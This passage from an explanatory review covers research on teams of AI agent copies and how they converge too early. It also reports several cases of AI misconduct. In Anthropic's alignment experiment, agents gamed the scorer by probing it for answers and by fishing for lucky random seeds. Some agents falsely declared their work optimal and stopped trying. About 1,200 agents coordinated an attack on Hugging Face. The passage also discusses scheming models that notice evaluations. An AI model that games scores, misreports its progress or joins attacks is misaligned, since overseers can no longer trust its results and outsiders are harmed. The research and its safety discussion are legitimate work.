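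The same difficulty arises when one member knows more than the rest. Suppose a group of five votes, and one member is an expert who is right 90% of the time while the other four are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 79% of the time, which is less often than the expert alone. If the other four are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the four outvote the expert whenever they disagree. Among copies, the expert may just be the one that read the right manual or ran the decisive test. Voting is therefore a particularly poor way for copies to settle a question.

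### Tests of fewer links

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a planted expert, in an experiment on network structure. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge and reasoning. They answered in a fixed order, and each read the answers of the earlier agents it was linked to. The networks ranged from a complete graph to a chain, in which each agent reads only the answer of the one before it.

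Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer changed. They also took 500 questions that the group had answered wrongly and gave one agent the right answer. More links helped both wrong and right answers spread. Planted errors had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the complete network, and planted right answers had 10.5% more effect in the complete network than in the chain. The measure divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, which lowers the scores of dense networks, so the unadjusted differences are probably larger.

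The groups answered most accurately with a moderate number of links. Shen and colleagues conclude that accurate agents should have many links and error-prone agents few. That is sensible advice for a quiz, where past scores show which agents are accurate. On an open research question, nobody yet knows which agents are accurate, and copies of the same model have no lasting differences in accuracy.

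This result resembles the Zollman effect but has a different cause. The quiz agents are not testing methods, so fewer links help them only by stopping a wrong answer from reaching everyone. The best number of links depends on how often the agents make mistakes. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be better at rejecting another agent's error.

The map experiment by He and colleagues is more like research, since the agents have to search and their choices determine what they learn. Besides testing random first guesses, He and colleagues tested whether slow networks do better on rugged landscapes, as Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts. They used maps of three levels of difficulty and found no sign of this advantage for any kind of agent. The test was limited, however, because games were short and, as in the original experiment with people, the networks differed in how fast information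 travelled but not in how many neighbours each agent had. Each guess also returned an exact score, so no agent could abandon a good area because of an unlucky result, as researchers in Zollman's model do.

The experiment is a clear example of premature consensus among copies. With the ordinary prompt, groups came within a point of the highest possible score in only 25% to 54% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map. With random first guesses, they did so in 62% to 76%. In both conditions the members of a group ended up crowded together, so many groups had agreed on a place that wasn't the best.

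He and colleagues ran the same games with simple statistical programs in place of language models. Each program estimated the score of every square and the uncertainty of that estimate, and gave some preference to squares with high uncertainty. The sixteen programs in a group followed the same rule, started from random squares, saw the same kind of information as the language models and ended up just as crowded together. They came within a point of the top score in 91% to 99% of games. These programs suit smooth maps, and no one has such a map of a research field. But their success shows that identical searchers can share everything with their neighbours and still agree on the right place, if each one keeps exploring uncertain options before it settles.

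## Experiments comparing communicating and independent agents on scored tasks

Most of the groups in those conversations had no way to find out who was right. Communication looks much more useful when agents can test their work against a score. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It compared teams of identical agents with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. Every team member could read everything the others posted, so each team was a complete network, the arrangement that often did worst in Zollman's simulations. The teams still did better on three of the four kinds of task, and they usually succeeded at one game that no lone agent ever had.

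### Five agents with a shared log

Each team worked in a shared folder that held a message log, a record of failed ideas and a list of scores. No agent had an assigned role. Park and colleagues first tested the teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games too easily to show a difference. For each of the 25 games, the researchers ran 64 agents alone, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five.

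| Agents | Games solved by a team | Games solved by the best of as many lone agents | Lone agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The five-agent teams succeeded on only four of the 25 games. On one of these, LP85, 65% of the teams succeeded, but none of the 64 lone agents did. On another, the success rate was 100% for teams and 40% for the best of five lone agents. On the other two, teams succeeded 20% and 15% of the time, compared with 8% on each for the best of five lone agents.

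The comparison with 33 agents is fragile because only one of the 64 lone agents solved each of those last two games. A group of 33 drawn from the 64 matches the team only because it has a 52% chance of including each of these lucky agents, and it still never solves LP85. If either of those agents had failed, matching the team would have taken all 64. The result on LP85 is much stronger evidence than the multiplier.

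Communicating agents trailed lone agents until each agent had produced about 400,000 output tokens, presumably because posting and reading take effort before any agent has found much worth reading. When Park and colleagues gave each member of a five-agent team only a fifth of the usual number of moves, no team got past the first level of LP85, and the teams did worse than one agent with the same total number of moves. With the full allowance, the teams used nearly twice as many tokens as five lone agents, but matching a team's performance with lone agents would have taken 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used.

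### Longer tasks with a running score

The second task was to write a program that packs shapes made of up to ten squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled, and agents could submit programs for scoring as often as they liked. The third task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.

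| Task, model and time limit | Best lone agent | Best team | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Digit recognition, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

These are the best runs, so they don't show how well a typical team does. The three-hour comparison gave both sides equal total effort, with 20 teams of three against 60 lone agents. The best Sonnet team with 72 hours did worse than the best with three hours. Park and colleagues attribute this to having only two long team runs, which implies that luck matters a great deal. The digit result comes from a single team and four lone agents.

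The four agents on the digit team began with different designs. One then found a network that reuses the same small set of filters nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it. At that point the program took up 5,329 bytes. The quick agreement looked at first like premature consensus, but the agents went on to improve different parts of the shared design. One compressed the final layer, and another restricted many of the stored numbers to five values so that they would compress better. The agent that had introduced the design later fell behind, then retook the lead by combining its own version with another agent's final layer. Nobody knows whether one of the abandoned designs would have led to an even smaller program.

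The teams had no such advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks. Pairs of communicating agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The gap is only one or two tasks, and the teams were run only twice. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because it counts a success if either attempt passes the official test, which runs only after the agents have finished. Someone without that test would have to choose between the two attempts, and choosing at random would succeed 52.5% of the time, so the team would be the better option.

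Anthropic compared the 45 coordinating agents in its bug hunt with independent agents that searched the same software. The two searches had few findings in common. But Anthropic told the independent agents where to look and let the coordinating agents choose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of communication.

### How a score makes agreement useful

Park and colleagues attribute their results to what they call verified progress sharing. Suppose a task has three steps, and two agents would take the following numbers of hours to find each one.

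| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Agent B alone | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Both, sharing each step | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* needs for step *j*, the faster of the independent agents finishes after minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ, and the team finishes after Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ. The team is never slower, because it completes each step in the time its fastest member needs for that step, even if no single agent is fastest at every step.

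The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which takes a lone agent an hour on average, and a discovery is equally likely at any moment. The chance that five agents finish within four hours is then:

| How the five agents work | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Independently | 4% |
| Sharing each step, all searching differently | 99.5% |
| Sharing, but with so much duplication that they amount to two searchers | 28% |
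| Sharing, but all making the same search | 0.8% |

If all five agents make the same search after every discovery, they do worse than if they had never communicated. But even two distinct lines of search are enough for the team to do far better than five isolated agents.

The model may also explain the Terminal-Bench result. If agents can't confirm any progress until the task is over, the whole task is effectively one step, and sharing doesn't help.

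A verifier helps because agents can agree on what to build from without agreeing on what to try next. They can all start from the best program so far and each change a different part of it. A failed change wastes some time but leaves the best program intact. Zollman's researchers can't do this, because once they agree on a method, they test only that one.

Park and colleagues offer the model as a teaching example. It assumes that every confirmed improvement is a step toward the goal, so it contains no local optima, which were the main danger in the landscape simulations. In the three-choice case, copying a colleague with a higher score led to a dead end even though the score was accurate, because a score measures how good a result is and not what it will lead to.

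### The rules behind the teams' success

Park and colleagues' teams could share everything, but their instructions discouraged early agreement. Each agent had to claim a slot and write down its approach before starting, and it had to choose a different approach if an agent in a lower-numbered slot had already taken that one. An agent could adopt a colleague's approach only if that approach did clearly better on a measured and reproduced result, if its own approach was blocked, or if time was running out. Even then, it had to keep one real difference until the very end. Agents also had to spend part of their effort trying to disprove the leading idea.

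These rules supply some of the variety that copies lack. The experiment therefore shows that copies in a complete network can do very well if somebody makes them spread out first. It can't show how well they would do with unrestricted sharing, because Park and colleagues used the same communication rules in every team.

The instructions may also have helped in ways that had little to do with communication. They required agents to keep working until time ran out and to switch to a structurally different method after three attempts without improvement. Park and colleagues describe no matching instructions for the lone agents, which may have given up sooner. In the grid games, team members who got ahead also had to wait for the slowest, which gave everyone time to read the notes. A fairer test would give lone agents the same instructions on persistence and changing methods, and would add a team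 that shared a log but had no rules about variety.

### What happens when a team loses one of its parts

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) removed parts of an AI research team one at a time. In the full team of nine Sonnet 4.6 agents, three "analysts" propose experiments and the other six carry them out. The agents form their own groups around research directions, comment on each other's proposals and regroup when progress stalls. Gao and colleagues tested five versions of the team on three biomedical prediction tasks, where higher scores are better, and on training a small language model, where lower scores are better.

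| Version | Drugs that block a heart channel | Communication between cells | Drugs that bind to plasma proteins | Language model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No comments between agents | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Fixed groups | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| No analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| Independent agents | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

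The full team did best on every task, and on the cell-communication task it scored more than twice as high as the independent agents. But the agents that shared results without commenting on them did worse than the independent agents on two of the four tasks. On the heart-channel task, all three partial teams did worse than the independent agents. Gao and colleagues conclude that each part of the team prevents a different kind of failure. Luck could produce a similar pattern, though, since Gao and colleagues report only one figure for each version on each task and give no range.

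Another of their tests suggests that a team can search more widely than a single agent. Both started from a language-model training program that a team had already improved, and both received the same list of failed ideas. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program. The single agent found none in 100. It never tried the team's first improvement, a change in the order of a normalisation step. The test matched the number of experiments, but the team used more reasoning.

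Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, tested the effect of sharing alone more directly. Groups of four agents tried to write fast GPU kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. In some groups the agents worked independently, in others they shared their findings, and in others they shared findings and also had specialised roles. The table gives the change in running time compared with independent agents, so negative numbers mean faster kernels.

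| Model | Kernel | Sharing alone | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | first | −9% | −10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | second | −13% | −26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | third | −16% | −27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | fourth | −1% | −2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | first | +31% | −12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | second | +13% | −25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | fourth | −11% | −20% |

Luna didn't produce a correct version of the third kernel under any arrangement. Sharing alone helped in five of the seven remaining cases and made results considerably worse in the other two. If sharing made no difference, it would still appear to help in at least five of seven cases about 23% of the time. Groups with roles did best in all seven cases, which is much harder to attribute to chance. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't test roles without sharing, so the roles may account for most of the gain. They also didn't repeat any runs or measure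 how varied the agents' approaches were.

In their system, the agent in charge may pass an unsolved problem to only one other researcher, but it may pass a solution to anyone who could use it. This should keep the whole team from adopting the same uncertain diagnosis when one agent has difficulty. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test it separately.

### Duplicated work and agents that stop trying

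Agents may duplicate each other's work even when one has posted a note saying what it is working on. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined runs of CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share findings through a common memory, in *Stateless Language Agents*. In one run, two agents added the same feature to the same version of a program and got the same score. Their work overlapped again on the next feature, although one of them had posted a note claiming it.

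Zhang and colleagues prefer to have an "Advisor" agent assign the work. The Advisor reads a summary of all the results and gives each worker a specific experiment. Workers can't see each other's work, so they learn about other lines of research only through their assignments. The Advisor resembles Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, except that it can be wrong. When the task was to speed up a program for a simulated processor, all three runs of this system beat all nine runs of three rival systems, including CORAL. Without assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature.

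The comparison with CORAL doesn't isolate the value of limited contact, because the systems differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting workers see more than their own task. This worsened the result by only 5 to 11 processor cycles in a test of 100 million tokens, but by 224 cycles in a full run of a billion. As in several of the experiments with people, a short trial would have given little sign of the eventual harm. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so this kind of coordination takes little compute.

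A team can also stall because its members give up. In another CORAL run, the agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued until they had used a billion. They kept declaring their solutions optimal, and they took no action in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, attribute stalls of this kind to the agents' accumulated history. They delete every agent's conversation and all earlier candidates, keep only the best solution, and restart every agent from it. On four tasks, a team of four agents that did this three times beat four independent agents by 10% on average for the same money. No team kept its history for the whole budget, so this result alone can't separate the effect of forgetting from that of communication.

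A second experiment comes closer to doing so. Tan and colleagues took agents that had stalled on a programming-contest problem and let each make 30 more proposals, either with or without its history.

| Agents | Gain with history | Gain after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Communication did not prevent the stall. Forgetting helped all three groups at little more than half the cost, because long histories are expensive to process. Tan and colleagues say forgetting works best with a team, but the evidence is weak because the team's gain varied a lot over three repetitions and the team started from a lower score. Multiplying the starting scores by the average gains gives about 1.05 million points for the independent agents and about 1.04 million for the team.

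The agents may have stalled because their edits had become too small. Over the first ten proposals after the split, the typical agent that forgot its history changed 40 lines at a time, while the typical agent that kept it changed 6. Agents that make only small changes are likely to get stuck at a local optimum. Restarting all the agents from the same solution helped even though it removed the variety in their starting points, apparently because agents without their history made larger changes. Stopping agents from communicating would not have the same effect, since a lone agent's edits also shrink.

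Forgetting conflicts with another popular remedy, which is to record failed ideas so that nobody repeats them. Gao and colleagues' agents keep lists of these ideas, whereas Tan and colleagues delete such records. A list saves effort if the ideas were bad. But if an idea failed because of a bug or an unlucky measurement, deleting the record gives it another chance, which an abandoned method never gets in Zollman's original model. Zhang and colleagues take a middle course in which agents start every session afresh, but software keeps the results and records whether an idea scored badly or its code didn't work.

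### When the score misleads

All these systems depend on scores, which can be wrong in ways that sharing makes worse. The simplest problem is noise. If a team tries 100 changes that have no real effect, the luckiest will look better than the original by about 2.5 times the typical random error. A team that adopts the highest-scoring change will then build on one that did nothing, and may drop a better idea that was unlucky. Gao and colleagues' agents guard against this by retesting any improvement small enough to be noise before the team adopts it.

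The digit-recognition record shows how repeated testing can let a program pass by chance. The winning program classified 99.41% of 10,000 test images correctly, one image more than the threshold required. Random variation in a test of this size is typically about eight images either way. The agents couldn't see the test images, but they could keep submitting variants until one passed. Versions that used ten or eleven of certain features failed before one with twelve succeeded. On new images, the program's accuracy might well be slightly below 99.4%. The lone agents could also keep submitting variants, so this doesn't explain why the team beat them.

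A score may also measure only part of the goal. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The checker available to the agents confirms that the answer is an eigenvalue and reports the speed, but doesn't check that it is the largest. A team could agree on a fast program that finds the wrong eigenvalue. As with the stain in the 1954 ulcer study, more testing with the same checker would not reveal the mistake.

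Even when the score is accurate, agents that drop every idea with a poor first score can miss later improvements. In the best packing run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many filled squares as possible. Its program was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent then rebuilt the method from the first one's description, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to raise the team's score above 0.90. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, an agent's bold change to a program that took 1,201 processor cycles first slowed it to 1,409. After the agent borrowed a trick from another agent, the program took 1,136.

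Agents can agree early and still make steady progress. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours training a small language model to follow instructions and solve problems. Within the first hour, all four had built on the same public collection of reasoning examples, but every new best model after hour 21 combined training done by several agents. The final model scored 67.3 on the tests the agents could use, slightly above the developer's own version, which scored 66.5. It also did slightly better on a second set of tests that the agents didn't know existed, so the gains extended beyond the scores they were trying to improve.

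The agents later tried a few alternatives to the shared recipe, but dropped them because they scored lower. Those scores aren't decisive, because each new approach was competing with one the whole team had been improving, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment. There were no independent agents for comparison, so we can't tell whether working separately would have produced a better recipe. The copies also shared a weakness. They noticed problems with the format, length and difficulty of their training examples, but rarely checked whether the answers in them were correct.

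## Populations of AI researchers already run by their builders

Anthropic has twice put teams of Claude copies to work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first attempt, which it reported in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem and read each other's findings on a forum. This setup closely resembles the example of ten copies with a message board. In one version of the experiment, the copies had to choose their own approaches.

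### Learning from a weak teacher

The problem comes from the worry that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to represent the people and a larger one to represent the capable system. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The small model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher had to train the larger model on those labels so that it outperformed the small one.

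The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher judges 60% of the pairs correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it had correct labels. A training method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

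The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The gap is very large, although the comparison is uneven because the copies worked for more hours, could start from the researchers' code, and could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

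### What assigned directions changed

Wen and colleagues compared two teams, each with nine copies of an AI model. In one team, each copy received a different suggested starting point, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The suggestions were deliberately vague, and the copies could then take any approach. The other team received no suggestions.

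The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies without directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69.

To track the variety of approaches, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method. One family was self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and another was data filtering. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the copies' current choices:

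*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of copies working in family *i*. The following examples show how the measure behaves for nine copies.

| How the nine copies are spread | Entropy in bits | Equally popular families that would give the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Five, two, one and one | 1.66 | 3.2 |
| Eight and one | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |

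If nine copies each picked a family at random, their choices would average about 2.5 bits of entropy and cover about six of the eleven families. Without directions, the copies soon concentrated on a few families, so the entropy fell. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse and found that the directions prevented it.

This is the most direct evidence so far that copies doing research agree too early and that a designer can prevent it, but it comes from one team in each setting. Wen and colleagues calculated the uncertainty ranges for the entropy by resampling the copies within a team, so the ranges don't measure how much a second team would have differed from the first. Claude's categories are also broad, so two self-training methods may have little in common. A method that combines three techniques has to go into one family.

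The directions may also have helped because they were hints from an experienced researcher, apart from any variety they added. A suggestion to look at interpretability tools, for example, could be useful even if all nine copies received it. Testing a third team whose members all had the same good hint would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Development notes for the system suggest that Claude has trouble producing varied ideas by itself. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, which led to much worse results than the vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, again including self-training, and more rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and copies that committed to one wasted compute.

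Wen and colleagues also considered evolutionary search, an automatic procedure that can preserve variety by giving extra weight to neglected approaches. They prefer to let the agents decide, because the procedure uses only an idea's score. If a badly chosen setting makes a method fail, the procedure may drop the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. An agent that investigates why a trial failed is less likely to abandon a good method after one bad result, the mistake Zollman's researchers make. These observations come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not validate them at full scale.

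### How far the winning methods carried

The copies could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One technique extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing the prediction for only one test example and checking whether the score rose or fell. Other copies tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score highest. On a mathematics task, one copy noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated scoring on the same test still tends to inflate the best result.

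Tests on new material are therefore more informative than the 0.97 score. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, because it relied on an ability that the strong model had for chat but not for code.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The test used a very simple way of reading the model's preferences, and according to the technical report, the method had scored 0.78, below the record. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production", which goes a little beyond the evidence from this one test. But the failure fits what Wen and colleagues found elsewhere,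 that the copies tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on. A varied team can still agree on a method that works only in the setting where it was developed.

### Five copies and a shared survey

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers followed this with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, one kind at a time. These behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers).

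They organised the work as follows:

1. Four "librarian" agents write a shared survey of published methods.
2. Five copies work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard, searches the web, ranks several candidate methods and describes its choice in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring agent checks the code for cheating.
4. The copy trains the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.
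5. The copy posts the result and code to the forum and starts again in a fresh session, with notes on what it has already tried.

The teams worked for up to 48 hours. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, depending on the failure.

The copies converged again. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues call each failure a "method monoculture" and attribute the pattern to the dominant literature, which every copy had read.

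Agreement isn't necessarily premature, since the popular method may be the best one. The copies also changed course on two of the ten failures, moving from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization once it scored better. Chen and colleagues report that the variety of the search didn't correlate with performance, because variety stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while scores kept improving. This is weak evidence, because they plot the best score so far, which can never fall. They also observe that teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, while the search was still fairly varied. But a team that chose its methods at random would also make most of its progress early, because each new record is harder to beat than the last.

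An experiment on jailbreaks by Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence about assigned directions. They ran three kinds of team seven times each. One had no human ideas, another gave all five copies the same idea from an experienced researcher, and the third gave each copy a different one. Different ideas widened the search at first, to an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per copy. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy when ten of a team's last eleven methods belong to one family. Neither kind of guidance improved the score, and the teams without guidance finished slightly ahead.

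This result, from 21 teams, seems to contradict the April result, which came from two. The studies differed in ways that could matter. The April directions were vague, while each August idea was a complete method that the copy had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. Specific ideas had already done badly in April. The August copies had also all read the same survey of a well-studied problem, and they were allowed to drop the human idea if another clearly performed better. Directions may help mainly when no method is the obvious favourite in the literature. The April team with directions may also have been lucky.

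Another test gives some reason to think the convergence made the results worse. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which a copy could train a method only if an AI judge with web search found it sufficiently surprising. Compared with the ordinary runs, the benchmark score was higher on sycophancy and about equal on power seeking. They then used Petri, a tool that tests models in long conversations, to compare the winning methods. On power seeking, the unusual method was much safer than preference optimization, the conventional method the ordinary team had agreed on, so a better method by this test had been available. On sycophancy, the unusual method was worse than the conventional one and barely improved on the untrained model. Each search was run only once, so these results are suggestive at most.

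The study provides less evidence on whether the copies should share their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the team closed 17.1% of the gap after 150 methods, compared with 23.3% when it had the forum. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs under identical conditions vary by more than this difference.

### Ten thousand agents with grants and conferences

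Anthropic's teams are small enough that a person can give every copy a direction. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe Research City, a much larger system that organises AI agents in imitation of human science. They begin with the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents built a message board and divided up the work of attacking the company Hugging Face. They conclude that a large population of agents will develop some organisation even if its designers don't provide one, so the designers should provide it.

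The system's builders report that about ten thousand agents have done research in it. Only a few hundred of these agents, the "principal investigators", choose projects. Each funded investigator directs a group of around a hundred agents. Investigators belong to labs with different mandates, and each has a tolerance for risk and a role as a maverick, follower or skeptic. Mavericks and followers are named after those in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, and skeptics propose replications and tests of other labs' claims.

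A human "mayor" controls the computing budget but doesn't assign projects. The mayor publishes a call for proposals, and every investigator in the invited labs either proposes a project or writes an argument against doing the work. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, one on method, one on value and one on boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals receive computing time. So far the labs have filed about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants.

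The labs present their results at periodic conferences, and the papers from one conference become literature for the next round of proposals. Citing Zollman's work, Asaria and colleagues intend the intervals between conferences to give labs time to test different approaches before everyone can see which one is ahead.

The first call was for ways to improve the early training of language models, with no technique suggested. Despite the roles and mandates, the work converged on one approach, called growth, in which a lab builds a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. Asaria and colleagues don't report how many proposals were for other approaches, or whether the panel rejected them, so we can't tell whether the investigators or the judges narrowed the range of approaches.

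The labs did disagree about growth itself. One of the first measured a small gain but couldn't say whether the compute used to train the small model should count against it. Later, a lab with no part in that work rebuilt the whole training process and counted the small model's compute toward the larger model's total. It reported that growth could reach the same quality with about 30% less compute. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested this claim, and their results didn't all agree. The mayor has opened a new call to settle the question.

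The lab with the 30% result had trained its baseline three times, and the gain was almost a hundred times larger than the differences between the three versions. That rules out chance variation between random seeds, but all three versions shared the same data and code. The lab had built its training data from scratch, and its baseline differed considerably from the earlier paper's. Such differences could explain why the labs disagree, and more repetitions within one lab would never have revealed them. If the labs had shared a single codebase, as Anthropic's teams in effect did, the disagreement would probably have stayed hidden.

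Separation between labs can still fail in unexpected ways. In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. A count of independent confirmations would then have included the same experiment twice.

Asaria and colleagues suggest that a central planner would have had to decide in advance that the accounting was the problem, while their system funded the lab that said so. This is doubtful, because the first lab had already stated the accounting question in its paper. A planner who read it could have assigned somebody to answer it, and the mayor had the labs' papers when writing each later call. Only a comparison could settle the point, and Asaria and colleagues haven't yet run their system against a planner, or against agents with no institutions, on the same budget. They cite an earlier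 test in which a network with review panels and reputations beat independent agents, but it used only 16 agents, a tiny fraction of the number in their system. No outside reviewers have assessed the labs' papers.

### Directions compared with institutions

Telling each copy where to start takes one sentence per copy and requires no new system, but it acts only once. In the jailbreak test, the variety was gone after a few methods per copy, because nothing in the system rewarded a copy for staying on its own path. In Research City, by contrast, a maverick remains a maverick in the next round of funding, and a lab can't copy another lab's latest result before the next conference.

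Institutions should therefore be better, in principle, at making variety last, and they are more likely to find an approach that no person thought to assign. But they add another stage at which shared preferences can do harm. If the judges run on the same model as the investigators, they will probably favor the same proposals, and a maverick's unusual idea won't get any computing time. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing a uniform panel to reviewers who all come from one school. They also found that the boldness judge scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale, and they don't know whether bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh. Equal harshness toward all proposals wouldn't change the ranking, but marking down the unusual ones in particular would defeat the panel's purpose.

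The two remedies overlap in practice, since the mayor gives each lab a mandate at the start, which is a kind of assigned direction. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either. Results for assigned directions were encouraging in one comparison and disappointing in a larger one. Institutions have only been tested in the small trial with 16 agents, which compared them with independent agents and not with agents given directions. For a single problem with a score, directions seem worth trying first because they are easy to set up, and a laboratory could reassign them whenever the copies start to crowd together. Institutions seem more useful when the agents also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

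### Alignment research that no score can check

Both of Anthropic's studies used problems with a score, which much of alignment research lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has argued that shared errors are especially dangerous when there is no score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies whether the next is safe to release. The plan ends with an overall judgement of how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

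Their argument starts from tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much to conclude from the results. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements of such decisions, the agents will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

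Shared errors do further harm when somebody combines the findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper would be reassuring 80% of the time if the model were safe and 40% of the time if it were scheming. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%.

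Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would look just as safe as an honest one. The same ten papers then leave a 9% probability of scheming, and a thousand more papers of the same kind would hardly change it. One reassuring paper that didn't depend on the theory would cut the probability to about 5%, but a population of copies may not produce such a paper, even though it can easily produce the other thousand.

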